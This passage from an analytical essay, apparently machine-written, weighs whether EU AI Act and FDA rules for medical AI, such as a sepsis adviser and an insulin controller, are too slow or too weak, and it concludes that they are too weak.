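But the estimate of 20 deaths depends on a benefit that no trial has shown for a learned sepsis policy. If the adviser instead raised mortality by two percentage points, releasing it early would cause 20 deaths rather than prevent them. Some of the delay is also avoidable, because hospitals can start running the adviser silently before the legal questions are settled, and an approved change plan can spare developers a new application for each update.

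The opposite complaint is that the rules let developers decide how their own systems are judged. "Appropriate" robustness could mean almost anything until standards define it, and the grace period protects older systems that may need the most scrutiny. Human oversight then has to compensate for these gaps. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that too many people see it as a "panacea".

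Regulators have a fair reason to avoid a single numerical standard, since an error that is harmless in an acne prescription could kill a patient in shock. They could still require each developer to state which errors it tested, how large they were and what happened to the patients. For these two products, the criticism that the rules are too weak is therefore more convincing than the criticism that they cause delay. The most dangerous fault for the insulin controller may be a sensor that drifts 3 mmol/L too high over two hours, and neither Article 15 nor FDA's decision-support guidance specifically requires testing for it.
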